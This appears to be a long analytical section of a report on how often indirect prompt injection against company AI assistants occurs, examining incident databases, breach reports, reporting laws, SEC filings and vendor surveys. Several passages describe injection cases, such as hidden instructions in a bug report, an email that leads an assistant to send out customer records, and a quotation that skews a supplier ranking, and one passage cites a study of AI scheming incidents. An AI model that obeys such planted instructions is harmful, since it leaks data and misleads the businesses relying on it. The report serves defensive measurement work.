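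Many flaws that lead to prompt injection are also specific to one company. If the invented valve manufacturer connects its purchasing assistant to the mail system without adequate checks, nobody else has that setup, so a public catalogue entry would help no one. Cline's mistake was of this type because it was in how the project had configured Claude. The public advisory that followed is about the altered package, and its description opens with a compromised publishing password. Someone who sorted advisories by their opening lines would probably classify this one under stolen credentials.

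Private bug reports can leave even less of a public record, because a vendor can pay the researcher, fix the flaw and publish nothing. Khan went public because his report went unanswered for 39 days. If Cline had fixed the problem on 2 January, the public might never have heard of it. The record therefore probably overrepresents vendors that respond slowly. A vendor with few published flaws may have secure products, or it may just fix flaws quickly without publishing them.

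Vulnerability records can also overcount real attacks. A researcher who tests ten assistants with the same trick may produce ten entries in a month without any victims. The number of entries depends on how many researchers are looking, which products interest them and how vendors respond.

### How incident lists choose their cases

OWASP, a community that publishes guidance on software security, compiles regular round-ups of AI incidents. OWASP (2025) describes its list for the second quarter of 2025 as a mix of documented exploits and vulnerability research, drawn from online sources and direct reports. Readers can submit cases through an online form.

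The later round-ups also cover only a selection of cases. OWASP says its report for the first quarter of 2026 isn't meant to be exhaustive, and its second-quarter report presents six cases that its editors chose. The first report runs to 11 April and the second begins on 1 April, so a case from the overlapping days could appear in both.

The lists cover AI security in general. According to SC Media's *AI-driven attacks target governments, cloud agents, supply chains*, one of the most significant cases in the first-quarter report was a breach of Mexican government agencies that exposed about 150 GB of data. The attackers used Claude and ChatGPT to plan and carry out the break-in. This didn't require hijacking an agency's own AI system, so the case should not count toward an injection rate.

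Two larger collections are the AI Incident Database and the OECD's monitor. Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026), in *Scheming in the wild*, note that such databases rely heavily, and sometimes exclusively, on news reports. This reliance favours events that are novel or emotive, involve a human story or cause serious measurable harm. Entries can also take months to appear.

Technical cases sometimes enter these databases without news reports. The five reports behind the Cline entry, AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680*, come from Khan, two security companies, the GitHub advisory and Cline itself. But the database could only collect them because somebody had investigated and published. Ezell and colleagues add that participation in these databases is voluntary, so entries usually lack the sensitive records that would explain how an injection succeeded.

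The database's editors list a new event as a "variant" under an existing incident if it has the same causes, harms and AI system. This keeps the collection readable, but a monthly count of incidents would show when a new method first succeeded and not how it spread.

The OECD monitor can err in the opposite direction, by counting vulnerabilities as incidents. Under the OECD's definitions, an AI incident leads to harm, while a hazard could plausibly lead to an incident. Capsule's discovery of flaws in Copilot Studio and Agentforce seems to be a hazard. The monitor nevertheless classifies it as an incident, with an AI-generated explanation that includes the claim that attackers had used the flaws to take data. The monitor's summary describes only vulnerabilities that Capsule discovered and both vendors patched. A researcher who relied on the label would record realised harm involving two companies'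 products without having identified a victim, so an automatic count of such labels wouldn't give even a lower bound on realised harms.

Shaffer Shane and colleagues looked for incidents in posts on X rather than in news reports. They collected 183,420 transcripts of AI conversations posted between October 2025 and March 2026, and identified 698 incidents related to scheming, meaning the covert pursuit of goals that conflict with what users or developers want. Their method could detect injections that a user noticed and posted, but it would miss the Gemini attack, in which the user's screen showed nothing unusual.

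### Verizon's breach report

Verizon's annual Data Breach Investigations Report draws on a much broader set of incidents. The 2026 edition covers more than 31,000 security incidents and over 22,000 confirmed data breaches in 145 countries, according to ThaiCERT's *Verizon DBIR Report Reveals AI Assisted Exploitation and Cyberattacks* (2026). If prompt injection were a common cause of breaches, one might expect it to appear there.

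Verizon's *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026), the press release for its Data Breach Investigations Report (DBIR), doesn't mention prompt injection. The AI findings it lists are that attackers are using AI to exploit known software flaws faster, and that the share of employees who frequently use AI tools at work rose from 15% to 45% in a year, with company data leaking through unapproved services. Security Boulevard's *The AI Governance Gap* (2026) describes a study in the DBIR, carried out with Anthropic, of how 793 attackers used AI. The study didn't examine attacks on companies' AI assistants.

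AI-assisted attacks are easily confused with the exploitation of software vulnerabilities in general. ThaiCERT's headline refers to AI-assisted exploitation and cyberattacks in 31% of recent breaches, but in Verizon's press release, that figure is the share of breaches that began with a software vulnerability, whether or not AI was involved.

A press release covers only the main findings, so the fact that this one doesn't mention prompt injection is weak evidence about the full data. If Verizon's analysts had checked all 22,000 breaches for prompt injection and found none, the calculation used for EchoLeak would show that it accounted for at most about 3 in 22,000 breaches of the kind Verizon collects, or one in 7,300. That would be strong evidence that prompt injection rarely caused recorded breaches in 2025.

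If the analysts had no category for prompt injection, finding no cases would be weak evidence that it is rare. They could accurately record a case like Cline as a stolen password, or as a breach through a supplier, a type that Verizon puts at 48% of all breaches, without noting that the theft began with a sentence in a bug report. If only one injection in twenty were labeled correctly, the upper limit would rise from one in 7,300 breaches to about one in 370.

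The data also come from 2025, before the Cline case and before many companies had given agents access to their systems. A collection of confirmed breaches can't include attacks in which no data leaves the company, such as one that makes a purchasing assistant rank the wrong supplier first.

### The argument from few confirmed cases

There are thousands of hostile web pages and dozens of demonstrations, but very few confirmed victims. One explanation is that attacks seldom succeed in practice. Criminals may find stolen passwords easier to use, and companies may require approval before their agents can reach anything valuable.

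The best argument for this reading is that large losses tend to become public. A company that loses millions has to explain the loss to its insurer, its customers and, if it is listed, its investors. Outsiders may notice even before the company does. The AI Incident Database's entry on Cline includes a report from the security company StepSecurity, whose monitoring system flagged the altered package 14 minutes after its release.

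This defence works even if most large losses stay private. Suppose only 5% become public with prompt injection correctly named as the cause. If 100 companies a year suffered such losses, an average of five cases would become public, and the chance of seeing none would be $e^{-5}$, or 0.7%. If only two companies did, the chance of seeing none would be about 90%. A year without any such report would therefore favour the lower figure by a factor of more than 130.

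A lack of public reports is almost no evidence of how often small incidents happen. If one skewed ranking or leaked quotation in 10,000 becomes public, the chance of a year without reports is almost 100% with two such incidents, 99% with 100, and still 37% with 10,000. The shortage of public cases is decent evidence against frequent, expensive and recognisable injections, but a company can't use it to estimate how often its assistant slightly favours a supplier.

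Large losses may also be hard to recognise as injections, because the public can learn that money or data was stolen without learning how the thief got in. Cline's altered package was public, but tracing it to an injection depended on a deleted bug report that an archive happened to have kept. If investigators usually trace a loss only as far as a stolen password, far fewer than 5% of large losses from injection would be published with the right cause. If the share were 0.1%, finding no published cases would be almost as likely after 100 such losses as after two.

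Some evidence suggests that companies do keep expensive cases private. IBM's 2026 report on the cost of data breaches gives an average loss of $5.89 million from prompt injection attacks on companies' AI systems, and no case in the table above has a documented loss of that size. Either the companies behind IBM's figure did not publicly disclose the cause of their losses, which would weaken the best argument that the rate is low, or some of them blamed prompt injection for losses with other causes.

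## What reporting laws make visible

Several laws require companies to report security incidents, so companies can't always keep an attack private. Whether those laws cover a prompt injection depends mostly on the damage it did, so the same technique can be reportable at one company and not at another.

Suppose the invented valve manufacturer also has an assistant that handles customer email. An outsider sends a message that looks like a product enquiry but contains instructions for the assistant, which then emails him 200 customer records with names, phone numbers and past orders. The company does business in Europe and the US, and its shares trade in New York.

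Reporting deadlines start only when a company knows or reasonably believes that an incident has happened. Reporting laws can therefore increase the share of detected incidents that companies report, but they do little to reveal incidents that nobody notices. If the 10,000 firms in the earlier example reported everything they detected, the authorities would receive 500 reports a year, half of them with a wrong or missing cause, and would know nothing about the other 2,000 incidents.

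### Who has to hear about 200 leaked records

The EU's privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), applies most clearly, because the names and phone numbers are personal data. The company has 72 hours to notify its data protection authority, unless the leak is unlikely to put the customers at risk. If the risk is high, the company must also tell the customers, according to Bright Defense's *EU Digital Omnibus Seeks 96-Hour GDPR Breach Deadline*. The authority needs to know what kind of breach it was, roughly how many people it affected and what the company is doing about it. A company could probably meet these requirements by describing an email that went to the wrong address, without mentioning hidden instructions.

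The authority may soon receive fewer such reports. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed extending the reporting deadline to 96 hours and requiring reports only for breaches likely to create a high risk, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025). A breach of a list of valve buyers might not meet that test, though a breach of a hospital's patient records probably would. The proposal was not yet law in May 2026, when member states were discussing a compromise text, the Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026).

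Two other EU laws require companies in particular sectors to report cybersecurity incidents. NIS2 covers larger companies in sectors that include energy, health and machinery manufacturing, and applies to incidents that cause or could cause severe disruption, serious financial loss or considerable damage to others. The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) covers "major" incidents at banks and other financial firms. The leak of 200 business contacts would probably not meet the NIS2 threshold, and DORA doesn't apply to a valve manufacturer. But both laws require a final report that includes the root cause, so a company that had traced a larger leak to a hostile email could explain that in the report.

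One leak can also produce several reports. If a bank notified both its privacy regulator and its financial supervisor, adding the two authorities' totals would count the incident twice. The Commission has proposed a central platform where a company could make a single filing under GDPR, NIS2, DORA and other rules (LexBlog, 2025). That could remove some duplicates, but Bright Defense reports that companies would not have to use the platform until 18 to 24 months after the proposal becomes law.

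In the US, a listed company must disclose a cybersecurity incident in a public filing with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the markets regulator, if it decides that the incident is material, meaning that a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. A leak of 200 contacts almost certainly isn't material for a manufacturer with a billion dollars in sales. Even if it were, the company could describe it as "unauthorised access to customer data" without mentioning the assistant.

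A broader US reporting duty is coming under the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) of 2022. According to National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* (2026), it will generally apply to companies above small-business size in 16 sectors, including critical manufacturing. They will have to report "substantial" incidents, such as those that cause a substantial loss of confidentiality or significantly disrupt operations. The leak would probably be too small to qualify.

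The rule will require incident reports to go to CISA, the US cybersecurity agency. It has been under White House review since 1 October. MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form* (2026) reports that it was still under review on 11 November and that its final terms and start date were unknown, though National Law Review expects it to take effect in early 2027. Until it does, only federal civilian agencies have to report incidents to CISA (Mascellino, *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits*, 2026).

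The EU's AI Act also requires providers of "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants, to report serious incidents. An ordinary email assistant isn't high-risk. Even for high-risk systems, providers have to report a hijacking only if it causes harm, according to *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026), a paper that draws on 23 experts from universities and industry. The duty has applied since 2 August 2026, but the EU has postponed the main requirements for high-risk systems to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system, so the duty probably has little practical effect before then.

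State laws on advanced AI in California, New York and Illinois focus more on model developers than on companies that use the models, so they would add little information about prompt injection inside those companies.

### A skewed recommendation

Now suppose nothing leaks. A supplier hides text in his quotation, the purchasing assistant ranks him first, and the manufacturer pays $20,000 more than it needed to. The table compares the two cases.

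| Duty | Deadline | Recipient | Public? | 200 leaked records | Skewed recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR | 72 hours after becoming aware | Data protection authority | Not normally | Probably reportable | No |
| NIS2 | 24 hours for a first warning, 72 hours for a fuller notice | National cybersecurity authority | Not normally | Probably not | No |
| DORA, if the company were a bank | 4 hours after classifying the incident as major, and within 24 hours of becoming aware | Financial supervisor | Not normally | Only if major | No |
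| SEC filing | Four business days after deciding that the incident is material | SEC and investors | Yes | Almost certainly not | No |
| CIRCIA, not yet in force | 72 hours after reasonably believing that it occurred | CISA | No | Probably not | No |
| AI Act | Generally 15 days | Market surveillance authority | No | No, unless the system is high-risk | No |

The skewed recommendation falls outside the GDPR because the attacker neither took nor changed any personal data. Under CIRCIA, the false ranking arguably damaged the integrity of the company's information, but a loss of $20,000 would hardly be substantial. The AI Act might apply if a hidden line in one CV made a system for screening job applicants rank other candidates lower. Even then, the provider would have to report it only if the result counted as one of the harms in the Act, such as a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights.

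Thresholds like these apply to each company separately. If the same supplier manipulated purchases at 500 manufacturers and gained $20,000 from each, the total would be $10 million, but no manufacturer would have to report an incident. Companies are also least likely to notice attacks this small.

CIRCIA could still provide a known number of companies to divide by, which most sources lack. CISA estimated that its proposed rule would cover about 316,000 organisations, according to Mondaq's *CIRCIA Rule Advances, Bringing New Cyber Reporting Requirements Closer* (2026). If 158 of them reported a substantial prompt injection in one year, the rate would be at least one per 2,000 organisations. The true rate could be higher because some attacks would go unnoticed and companies may not have to report to CISA if they have already reported to certain other agencies. CISA could calculate even this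 minimum only if it could tell which reports involved prompt injection.

### What the forms record

The current form may make that difficult. On 9 November 2026, CISA released a new version of the form for voluntary reports, with more detailed questions about whether an incident involved malware, social engineering, hacking or an insider. Companies describe the attacker's behaviour using ATT&CK, a catalogue of techniques from the research organisation MITRE. MITRE keeps a separate collection for attacks on AI.

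CISA's draft *Prioritized Voluntary Incident Reporting Form Question Set* has six main incident types: malware, error, hacking, social engineering, misuse of assets and "other". None of them mentions AI. The leak of 200 records could count as social engineering, because the email contained a deception, or as hacking, whose examples include SQL injection. It could also be an error, if the company had given the assistant more access than it needed. A company may choose several types, so companies with identical leaks could easily fill in the form differently.

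The draft also has a required question about where in the company's networks the access or disruption took place. If a vendor hosts the assistant, the best available answer may be "unknown". CISA could still find some injections in the written summaries if the companies had identified the cause and described it in recognisable words.

Pustozerova and colleagues argue that existing approaches to incident reporting don't account for how agents work. An agent may take dozens of steps between reading a hostile email and causing harm, and its behavior may vary with what it has stored or which tools it chooses. The table applies their main recommendations to the leak.

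| Feature of the agent | What a report on the leak should explain |
|---|---|
| Memory | Whether the assistant saved the hostile text and could act on it again |
| Origin of data | Which email contained the instructions |
| Autonomy | Whether the assistant was allowed to send email by itself, and whether anyone approved this message |
| Tools | Which tools it could use, which it did use, and with what inputs |
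| Delegation and identity | Who started the task, and whose permissions the assistant used to open the customer file |

The experts distinguish between what an agent could do by design and what it did during the incident. For example, the manufacturer's policy might require an employee to approve every outgoing email, but the employee may have turned on automatic approval to save time. A form that covered only the policy would misrepresent how the records got out. The experts also recommend documenting how agents communicate with each other, since hostile instructions can spread between them.

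The list that Pustozerova and colleagues propose is based on expert opinion. They didn't audit a sample of official forms or test whether investigators reach better conclusions with the extra information. They also leave open which items should be mandatory, and warn that too much paperwork could cause problems. Most of the list isn't necessary for counting incidents. A single box for "instructions hidden in content that an AI system read" would help more than a complete record of every tool call, although an investigator might need that record to know whether to tick the box.

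### What companies tell investors

Besides reporting material incidents, companies that file with the SEC have to describe the main risks to their business. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) examined whether these descriptions covered the kinds of AI incidents the companies were involved in. The researchers collected 9,001 incidents from three public databases and 18,229 filings from 328 companies. An AI model sorted both into the same 24 types of risk, such as privacy, discrimination or security vulnerabilities, and a second model and a human coder checked samples. For 1,901 of the incidents, a company involved had made suitable filings before and after.

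| Where the incident's type of risk appeared | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| In filings before and after the incident | 845 | 44.5% |
| Only after the incident | 99 | 5.2% |
| Only before the incident | 7 | 0.4% |
| In neither | 950 | 50.0% |

The researchers call the 950 incidents in the last row "missed" because the company's filings didn't mention that general type of risk. The label doesn't mean that the company concealed the incident or broke the law. A company could "cover" an incident with a vague warning about AI and never mention the event itself. Companies reported only 33 of the 1,901 incidents (1.7%) themselves.

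This 1.7% is an unreliable estimate of $p_{\text{disclose}}$, the chance that a company discloses an incident once it has found the cause. All 1,901 incidents were already in public databases, which rely largely on news coverage, so the sample left out any incident that a company had managed to keep quiet. Many of the incidents it did include were unlike prompt injection, such as crashes of Tesla cars with driver assistance switched on, and may not have been material to investors.

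The study includes a related example from Meta, which named prompt injection as a risk in its January 2026 annual report. In April, hackers got the company's AI support assistant to reset passwords for Instagram accounts. This was direct manipulation, because the hackers typed their requests into the chat themselves. In its next quarterly report, Meta changed its statement that its AI projects "may introduce" new vulnerabilities to "have introduced", but it didn't acknowledge that the risk had materialised. The study counts the incident as covered.

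Anyone who searched company filings for "prompt injection" would therefore be counting warnings, which could rise quickly without any change in the number of attacks. The share of companies whose filings described any harm from AI grew from 13% at the end of 2022 to 57% in the third quarter of 2026. Companies began disclosing a new type of AI risk 972 times, but only 6% of those disclosures came within a year of an incident of that type involving the company itself. Allmendinger and colleagues found that companies mostly added these risks at around the same time, after the release of ChatGPT.

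The 50% figure also depends on how finely the researchers divided the risks. With seven broad categories instead of 24, the missed share falls to 42%. If any mention of harm from AI counts as a match, it falls to 26%. The missed share also fell over time, from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026.

Five large companies account for 76% of the matched incidents, and private companies such as OpenAI aren't in the sample, so the results may not apply well to a typical company that buys an assistant from someone else. Companies that only used an AI system had disclosed the relevant risk beforehand in 24% of cases, compared with 58% for companies that only supplied one. The AI models may also have misclassified some incidents or filings. Because the researchers couldn't see what each incident cost, they can't tell whether a company left out an important risk or correctly judged it to be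 minor.

### Why companies keep quiet

When no law requires a report, a company has several reasons not to make one. Customers whose records leaked could use a detailed public report as evidence in a lawsuit. Mondaq's *Looming Incident Reporting Mandates* advises companies to involve lawyers when they assess an incident, so that the assessment is part of a privileged investigation, which opponents in court generally can't demand to see. The advice is sensible for the company, but following it can prevent researchers from seeing the best explanation of an attack.

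Contracts can have a similar effect, because a breach might entitle a customer to compensation or early termination, and an agreement with the assistant's vendor might restrict what the company can publish about the product. Concern for reputation can also have this effect. If one company in ten discloses its injections, that company may appear to be the least secure simply because it disclosed them.

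US securities law can also make a brief statement seem safer than a fuller one. As Allmendinger and colleagues explain, private investors can't sue under the main anti-fraud rule over a pure omission, although the SEC can still act. But a company may mislead investors if it describes a risk as hypothetical after it has happened. The SEC has settled such charges with Facebook, the education company Pearson, and Altaba, formerly Yahoo. A cautious lawyer might respond by disclosing the incident or removing the specific warning.

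Publishing details can also help attackers. In the Cline case, the hostile bug report followed wording from a researcher's publicly visible tests. But keeping the flaw private didn't protect Cline's users either, because the developers removed the vulnerable agent only after the researcher went public. Someone counting incidents needs to know only that an attack happened and what type it was, so a company can avoid part of this problem by publishing that much and leaving out the attack's exact text.

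Many companies object even to confidential reports. In comments on the CIRCIA proposal, they argued that it would overwhelm CISA with reports of low-impact incidents and collect sensitive information from victims, according to Mondaq's *CISA Reopens Comment Opportunity on Cyber Incident Reporting Requirements* (2026). The first objection is partly reasonable, since CISA probably doesn't need to know about every misdirected email. But a higher reporting threshold would exclude many of the small leaks and altered recommendations that injections can cause.

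The second objection is stronger for agents than for most software, because agents' logs may include customers' messages, business plans and passwords. Pustozerova and colleagues describe a scenario in which an attacker compromises a company to force it to file a report, hoping the report will expose the company's secrets. They suggest separating the evidence a company keeps from the smaller part it discloses. Ezell and colleagues similarly distinguish what belongs in an incident report from what companies should keep for investigators who ask for it.

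In the US, companies that report voluntarily to CISA can already have their information protected from public disclosure, as Mascellino notes. This may encourage more companies to report, but outsiders would learn about the incidents only if CISA published totals.

Even totals can reveal too much if a category contains only one or two companies. Pustozerova and colleagues therefore recommend standard categories broad enough that each contains several reports. This is hard for a rare attack. If CISA received 80 reports of prompt injection, five from each of 16 sectors, and published only figures of ten or more, a table by sector would show none of them. CISA could publish the total of 80, but a bank would still not know whether its sector had reported five cases or none.

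## Surveys that ask organisations about incidents

A company that would never publish an incident may still admit to it in an anonymous survey. Surveys also have a known number of respondents, so they can give the percentage of companies affected, which a collection of news reports can't. Polls by the software company ServiceNow found that 88% of UK firms (ITPro) and 92% of Indian firms (ETV Bharat, *Majority Of Indian Firms Hit By AI Agent Incident*, 2026) had experienced a security incident involving AI agents in the past year, but neither figure measures prompt injection.

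### What each survey counted

Other companies have asked narrower questions and got lower figures. *65% of Enterprises Have Seen AI Agents Act Out of Scope* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a survey by the research firm Enterprise Management Associates (EMA) for Cequence Security, which sells protection for AI agents. DIGIT's *Half of firms report AI agent security incidents* (2026) covers a survey by Gravitee, which sells software for managing agents. The research company Gartner (2025) asked about attacks that use an AI application's prompt. IBM's *One in Four Malicious Breaches are AI-Enabled* (2026) summarises the Ponemon Institute's annual study of data breaches, which includes attacks on AI models and applications. The last row of the table gives, for comparison, a survey on cyber attacks of every kind, the *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026) from the UK's Department for Science,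 Innovation and Technology (DSIT).

| Survey | Respondents | Event, as published | Period | Yes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ServiceNow, UK | Security leaders | Agent-related security incident | Past year | 88% |
| ServiceNow, India | 500 security leaders | AI agent security incident | Past year | 92% |
| EMA for Cequence | 202 IT and security leaders | Agent acted outside its intended scope or authorised access | None given in the summaries | 65% |
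| Gravitee | 900 technology leaders, UK and US | Agent-related security or privacy incident | Past 12 months | 52% |
| IBM and Ponemon | 602 organisations that had suffered a breach | Breach targeting AI models or applications | March 2025 to February 2026 | 21% |
| Gartner | 302 security leaders in three world regions | Attack on AI applications that used the prompt | 12 months to spring 2025 | 32% |
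| DSIT | 2,112 UK businesses | Any cyber breach or attack | 12 months to autumn 2025 | 43% |

The news reports on ServiceNow's polls don't give the wording of the question or define "incident". A respondent could have said yes because an agent deleted some files by mistake, because an employee gave it confidential data, or because a filter blocked an attack. Companies also respond differently when an agent exceeds its scope, so one might record an incident where another sees a routine request for approval. In another survey, reported in The Paypers' *CSA survey finds 82% of enterprises have unknown AI agents*, 38% of respondents required human approval in such cases, 24% required a log entry and 11% blocked the action automatically.

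EMA's results are easier to interpret because they separate harm from near misses. According to TechInformed, 29% of respondents reported a measurable impact on the organisation, 36% reported a near miss, just over a third knew of no such action and 1% were unsure. More than half of the respondents in the headline 65% therefore reported actions that someone caught before they did material harm. The 65% figure also doesn't distinguish hijacked agents from agents that made a mistake, and most of the harmful incidents in Wang, Alam and colleagues' collection had no attacker.

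The 29% does give a loose upper limit. If respondents answered correctly and would have counted a hijacked agent as acting out of scope, no more than 29% of these organisations knew of a prompt injection with a measurable impact. The limit doesn't cover unnoticed incidents, and it applies only to organisations with at least 1,000 employees that were deploying or evaluating agents, the group surveyed in Cequence Security's *94% of Enterprises Trust Their AI Agents Aren't Over-Provisioned*.

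Differences in the number of agents each firm ran could explain much of the gap between ServiceNow's 88% and Gravitee's 52%. In ServiceNow's UK poll, 89% of firms ran at least 100 agents, while only 16% of those in Gravitee's survey ran more than 150. Suppose each agent at every firm has a 0.4% chance of an incident in a year, independently of the others. A firm with 500 agents would then have about an 87% chance of at least one incident that year, compared with about 18% for a firm with 50.

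Two of Gravitee's results are hard to reconcile. In its survey, 52% of respondents said they had experienced an incident in the past 12 months, but 58% said they had revoked an agent's access during a live security incident. The second question may have covered a longer period, or some respondents may have remembered an incident only when they reached that question. Either way, the share who report an incident depends on what the question asks and what it prompts people to remember.

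Many respondents also lacked the records to work out what had caused an incident. Only one in eight respondents to Gravitee's survey could fully reconstruct what an agent had done 30 days earlier, and 46% of EMA's respondents couldn't easily produce a complete audit trail for that period. Cloud Security Alliance's *Enterprise AI Security Starts with AI Agents* (2026), a survey commissioned by the security company Zenity, found that nearly half of organisations had experienced an agent-related incident. But only 16% of its respondents were highly confident that they could detect threats specific to agents, and 44% had little or no confidence. Many of these respondents could only have guessed how many of their incidents were prompt injections.

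### Gartner's question about prompts

Gartner's question comes closest to covering prompt injection, but it doesn't separate direct from indirect attacks. Its example is attackers who write prompts to make a chatbot produce biased or malicious output, which sounds more like a user typing into a chat window than a supplier hiding text in a PDF. A respondent could reasonably have counted both kinds of attack.

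The 32% also counts failed attacks. A company with a public chatbot has very probably had visitors who tried to talk it out of its rules, so the true share among such companies should be close to 100%. Those that answered no may not have looked at the conversations, or may not have counted a bored customer as an attacker. The figure may therefore depend more on how closely companies monitor their chatbots than on how often people attack them.

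### IBM's sample of breached companies

All 602 organisations in IBM's study had suffered a data breach. According to the law firm Alston & Bird, 21% had a breach that targeted AI models or applications, up from 13% a year earlier. Estimating the rate among all companies requires multiplying the 21% by the share of companies that suffer a breach of the kind IBM studies. IBM's sample can't provide that share because it includes no unbreached companies. If 5% of companies had such a breach each year, about 1% would have an AI-related one, and if 20% did, about 4% would.

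The UK government's survey and IBM's study count very different events as breaches. The UK figure of 43% includes any phishing email that a business noticed, and the median business in that survey put the cost of its most disruptive breach or attack at £0. The average breach in IBM's study cost $4.99 million. The 43%, which would give 9%, therefore isn't a suitable figure to use here.

The rise from 13% to 21% could reflect more of the breached companies having AI systems, rather than attacks on AI becoming more likely to succeed. Suppose half of the breached companies had AI systems in the first year and 80% had them in the second. In each year, about 26% of the companies with AI systems would have had an AI-related breach. IBM's *13% of organizations reported breaches of AI models or applications* (2025) was the first edition of the study to cover AI security, so there are no earlier figures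 to compare it with.

The category is much broader than prompt injection. Baker Donelson's *Ten Takeaways from IBM's 2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2026) defines it as incidents involving the compromise of AI systems, training data or infrastructure. The theft of training data from a badly configured cloud server would count, even if no AI system had processed a hostile instruction. The headline figure of "one in four" in IBM's press release refers to breaches in which the attackers used AI themselves, mostly for deepfake impersonation and malware.

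A third category seems to lie behind IBM's comparison of costs. Joos (2026), in *92% of companies hit by AI security breaches lacked basic access controls*, reports an average of $5.33 million for incidents involving AI and $4.70 million for the rest. If those two groups made up the whole sample, about 46% of the companies would have to be in the AI group for the overall average to be $4.99 million:

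$$\frac{4.99 - 4.70}{5.33 - 4.70} \approx 0.46$$

That is more than twice the 21%. The AI group may include incidents in which employees used AI tools without permission, which Baker Donelson puts at 43%.

### The $5.89 million average

IBM's average loss of $5.89 million from prompt injection, mentioned earlier, comes from a small part of the sample. IBM's *AI‑powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge* (2026) doesn't give the number of organisations behind the average, but only 21% of the 602 surveyed, or about 126, had AI-related breaches. The most common causes were compromised connections to other software, such as plug-ins, and misconfigured cloud services, each named by 27%, or about 34 organisations. If prompt injection was an option in the same list, no more than about 34 organisations named it.

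An average from so few organisations can depend heavily on one of them. Suppose 20 organisations lost $117.8 million in total, an average of $5.89 million. If one of them lost $50 million, the other 19 lost an average of $3.6 million. IBM's article also gives an average of $6.07 million for model inversion, an attack that reconstructs a model's training data from its answers. If that average also came from 20 organisations, adding $4 million to a single prompt injection loss would make the prompt injection average higher.

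*Sex, Lies and Cyber-crime Surveys* (Florêncio and Herley, 2016) found this weakness in many surveys of online crime against consumers. In one survey of 4,000 people, 4.25% had been victims of identity theft, and 1.7% of those, or three people, had been victims of phishing. In a survey for the US Federal Trade Commission, the researchers discarded two implausible answers out of almost 5,000. Keeping them would have added $37.3 billion to the estimate of national losses, tripling it. Florêncio and Herley advise readers to discard any average loss published without the median or some other measure of how unequal the losses were.

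Neither IBM's press release nor its article gives a median for prompt injection. The $5.89 million figure is decent evidence that some organisations attributed expensive breaches to prompt injection. But an insurer shouldn't use it as the cost of a typical case, and it doesn't measure how many companies have such breaches.

### A random sample of UK businesses

The UK government's survey avoids several of these problems. The research company Ipsos selected businesses at random and interviewed 2,112 of them, mostly by phone, between August and December 2025. It then weighted the answers to match the size, sector and region of UK businesses. The survey excluded sole traders and businesses with no online presence. DSIT gives a margin of error of 2.6 percentage points for results near 50%. None of the published summaries of the vendors' surveys describes a random sample, so a margin of error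 based on their size alone would be misleading.

Even in this survey, the result depends mostly on how an incident is defined. Of the businesses interviewed, 43% had identified some kind of breach or attack, but just over half of those had identified only phishing. 19% had been victims of something that official rules count as a crime, and 3% of a cyber crime other than phishing.

DSIT warns that the survey may underestimate the number of breaches and attacks because it covers only those that organisations identified and were willing to report. Of the businesses that had identified any, 62% kept an internal record and 40% reported the most disruptive one to someone outside the business. The 40% can't be used as $p_{\text{disclose}}$ for prompt injection because it mostly concerns phishing, and a private report doesn't necessarily become public. Businesses also probably report smaller incidents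 less often.

The survey measures crimes involving ransomware, viruses and other malware, unauthorised access to data, online takeovers, denial of service (flooding a system with traffic) and phishing, with fraud counted separately. None of these categories is specific to AI. As with CISA's form, a leak caused by a hostile email could fit more than one category, here unauthorised access to data or phishing. A skewed ranking of suppliers doesn't fit any category well, although a business might call it fraud if it led to a bad purchase.

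An injection could also go uncounted in the crime figures when it is only one step in a larger attack. The survey follows the Home Office's counting rules, which prevent double counting by treating a linked series of events as one "principal" crime. If an attacker hijacked an assistant, stole a password and then installed ransomware, the published category wouldn't show how the attack began.

A random sample of all businesses would also contain few that could have had such an incident. Only 31% were using AI, adopting it or considering it, which is at most about 650 of the 2,112. If 1% of those had knowingly suffered an indirect prompt injection, the survey would find six or seven affected businesses. A specialised survey could interview more companies with agents, but it would need to select them at random to keep the main advantage of the government's design.

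### When false answers outnumber true ones

Suppose someone asked 1,000 randomly chosen firms with AI agents whether they had suffered an indirect prompt injection incident in the past year. The numbers in this example are invented. 2% of the firms have truly been affected, 30% of those know it, and 5% of the rest wrongly say yes. The number of yeses is

$$20 \times 0.30 + 980 \times 0.05 = 6 + 49 = 55$$

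The survey would give a rate of 5.5%, nearly three times the true rate, and about nine in ten of the "yes" answers would be false. The table gives the results for other assumptions, but still assumes that 30% of the affected firms are aware of their incident.

| Truly affected | Unaffected firms that say yes | True yeses | False yeses | Survey result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5% | 0 | 50 | 5.0% |
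| 2% | 5% | 6 | 49 | 5.5% |
| 10% | 5% | 30 | 45 | 7.5% |
| 2% | 10% | 6 | 98 | 10.4% |

If the true rate rose from 2% to 10%, the survey result would rise by only two points, a difference that chance could produce between two surveys of this size. A slightly vaguer question that doubled the false yeses would increase the result by more than that fivefold rise in incidents.

Florêncio and Herley give a simpler version of this problem. If 1% of people are victims of a crime and 1% are habitual liars, up to half of the reported cases could be invented. They argue that no sample is large enough to help when the crime is rarer than the lying. In the example above, asking 100,000 firms would still produce 5.5%, with a margin of error of about 0.14 points. Someone who knew how often each kind of firm answers wrongly could correct the result, but these surveys seldom measure that.

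Most of the false yeses could be honest mistakes. Florêncio and Herley note that respondents sometimes report experiences that the survey didn't mean to include. For example, someone tried to report the theft of $999,999 of intellectual property as identity theft. A security manager might count a consultant's test, an attack that the model ignored, or an agent's ordinary mistake as an incident. A firm whose analyst had mistaken false alarms for attacks would also answer yes. However, some companies that know about an incident will deny it, even anonymously, which lowers the number of true yeses.

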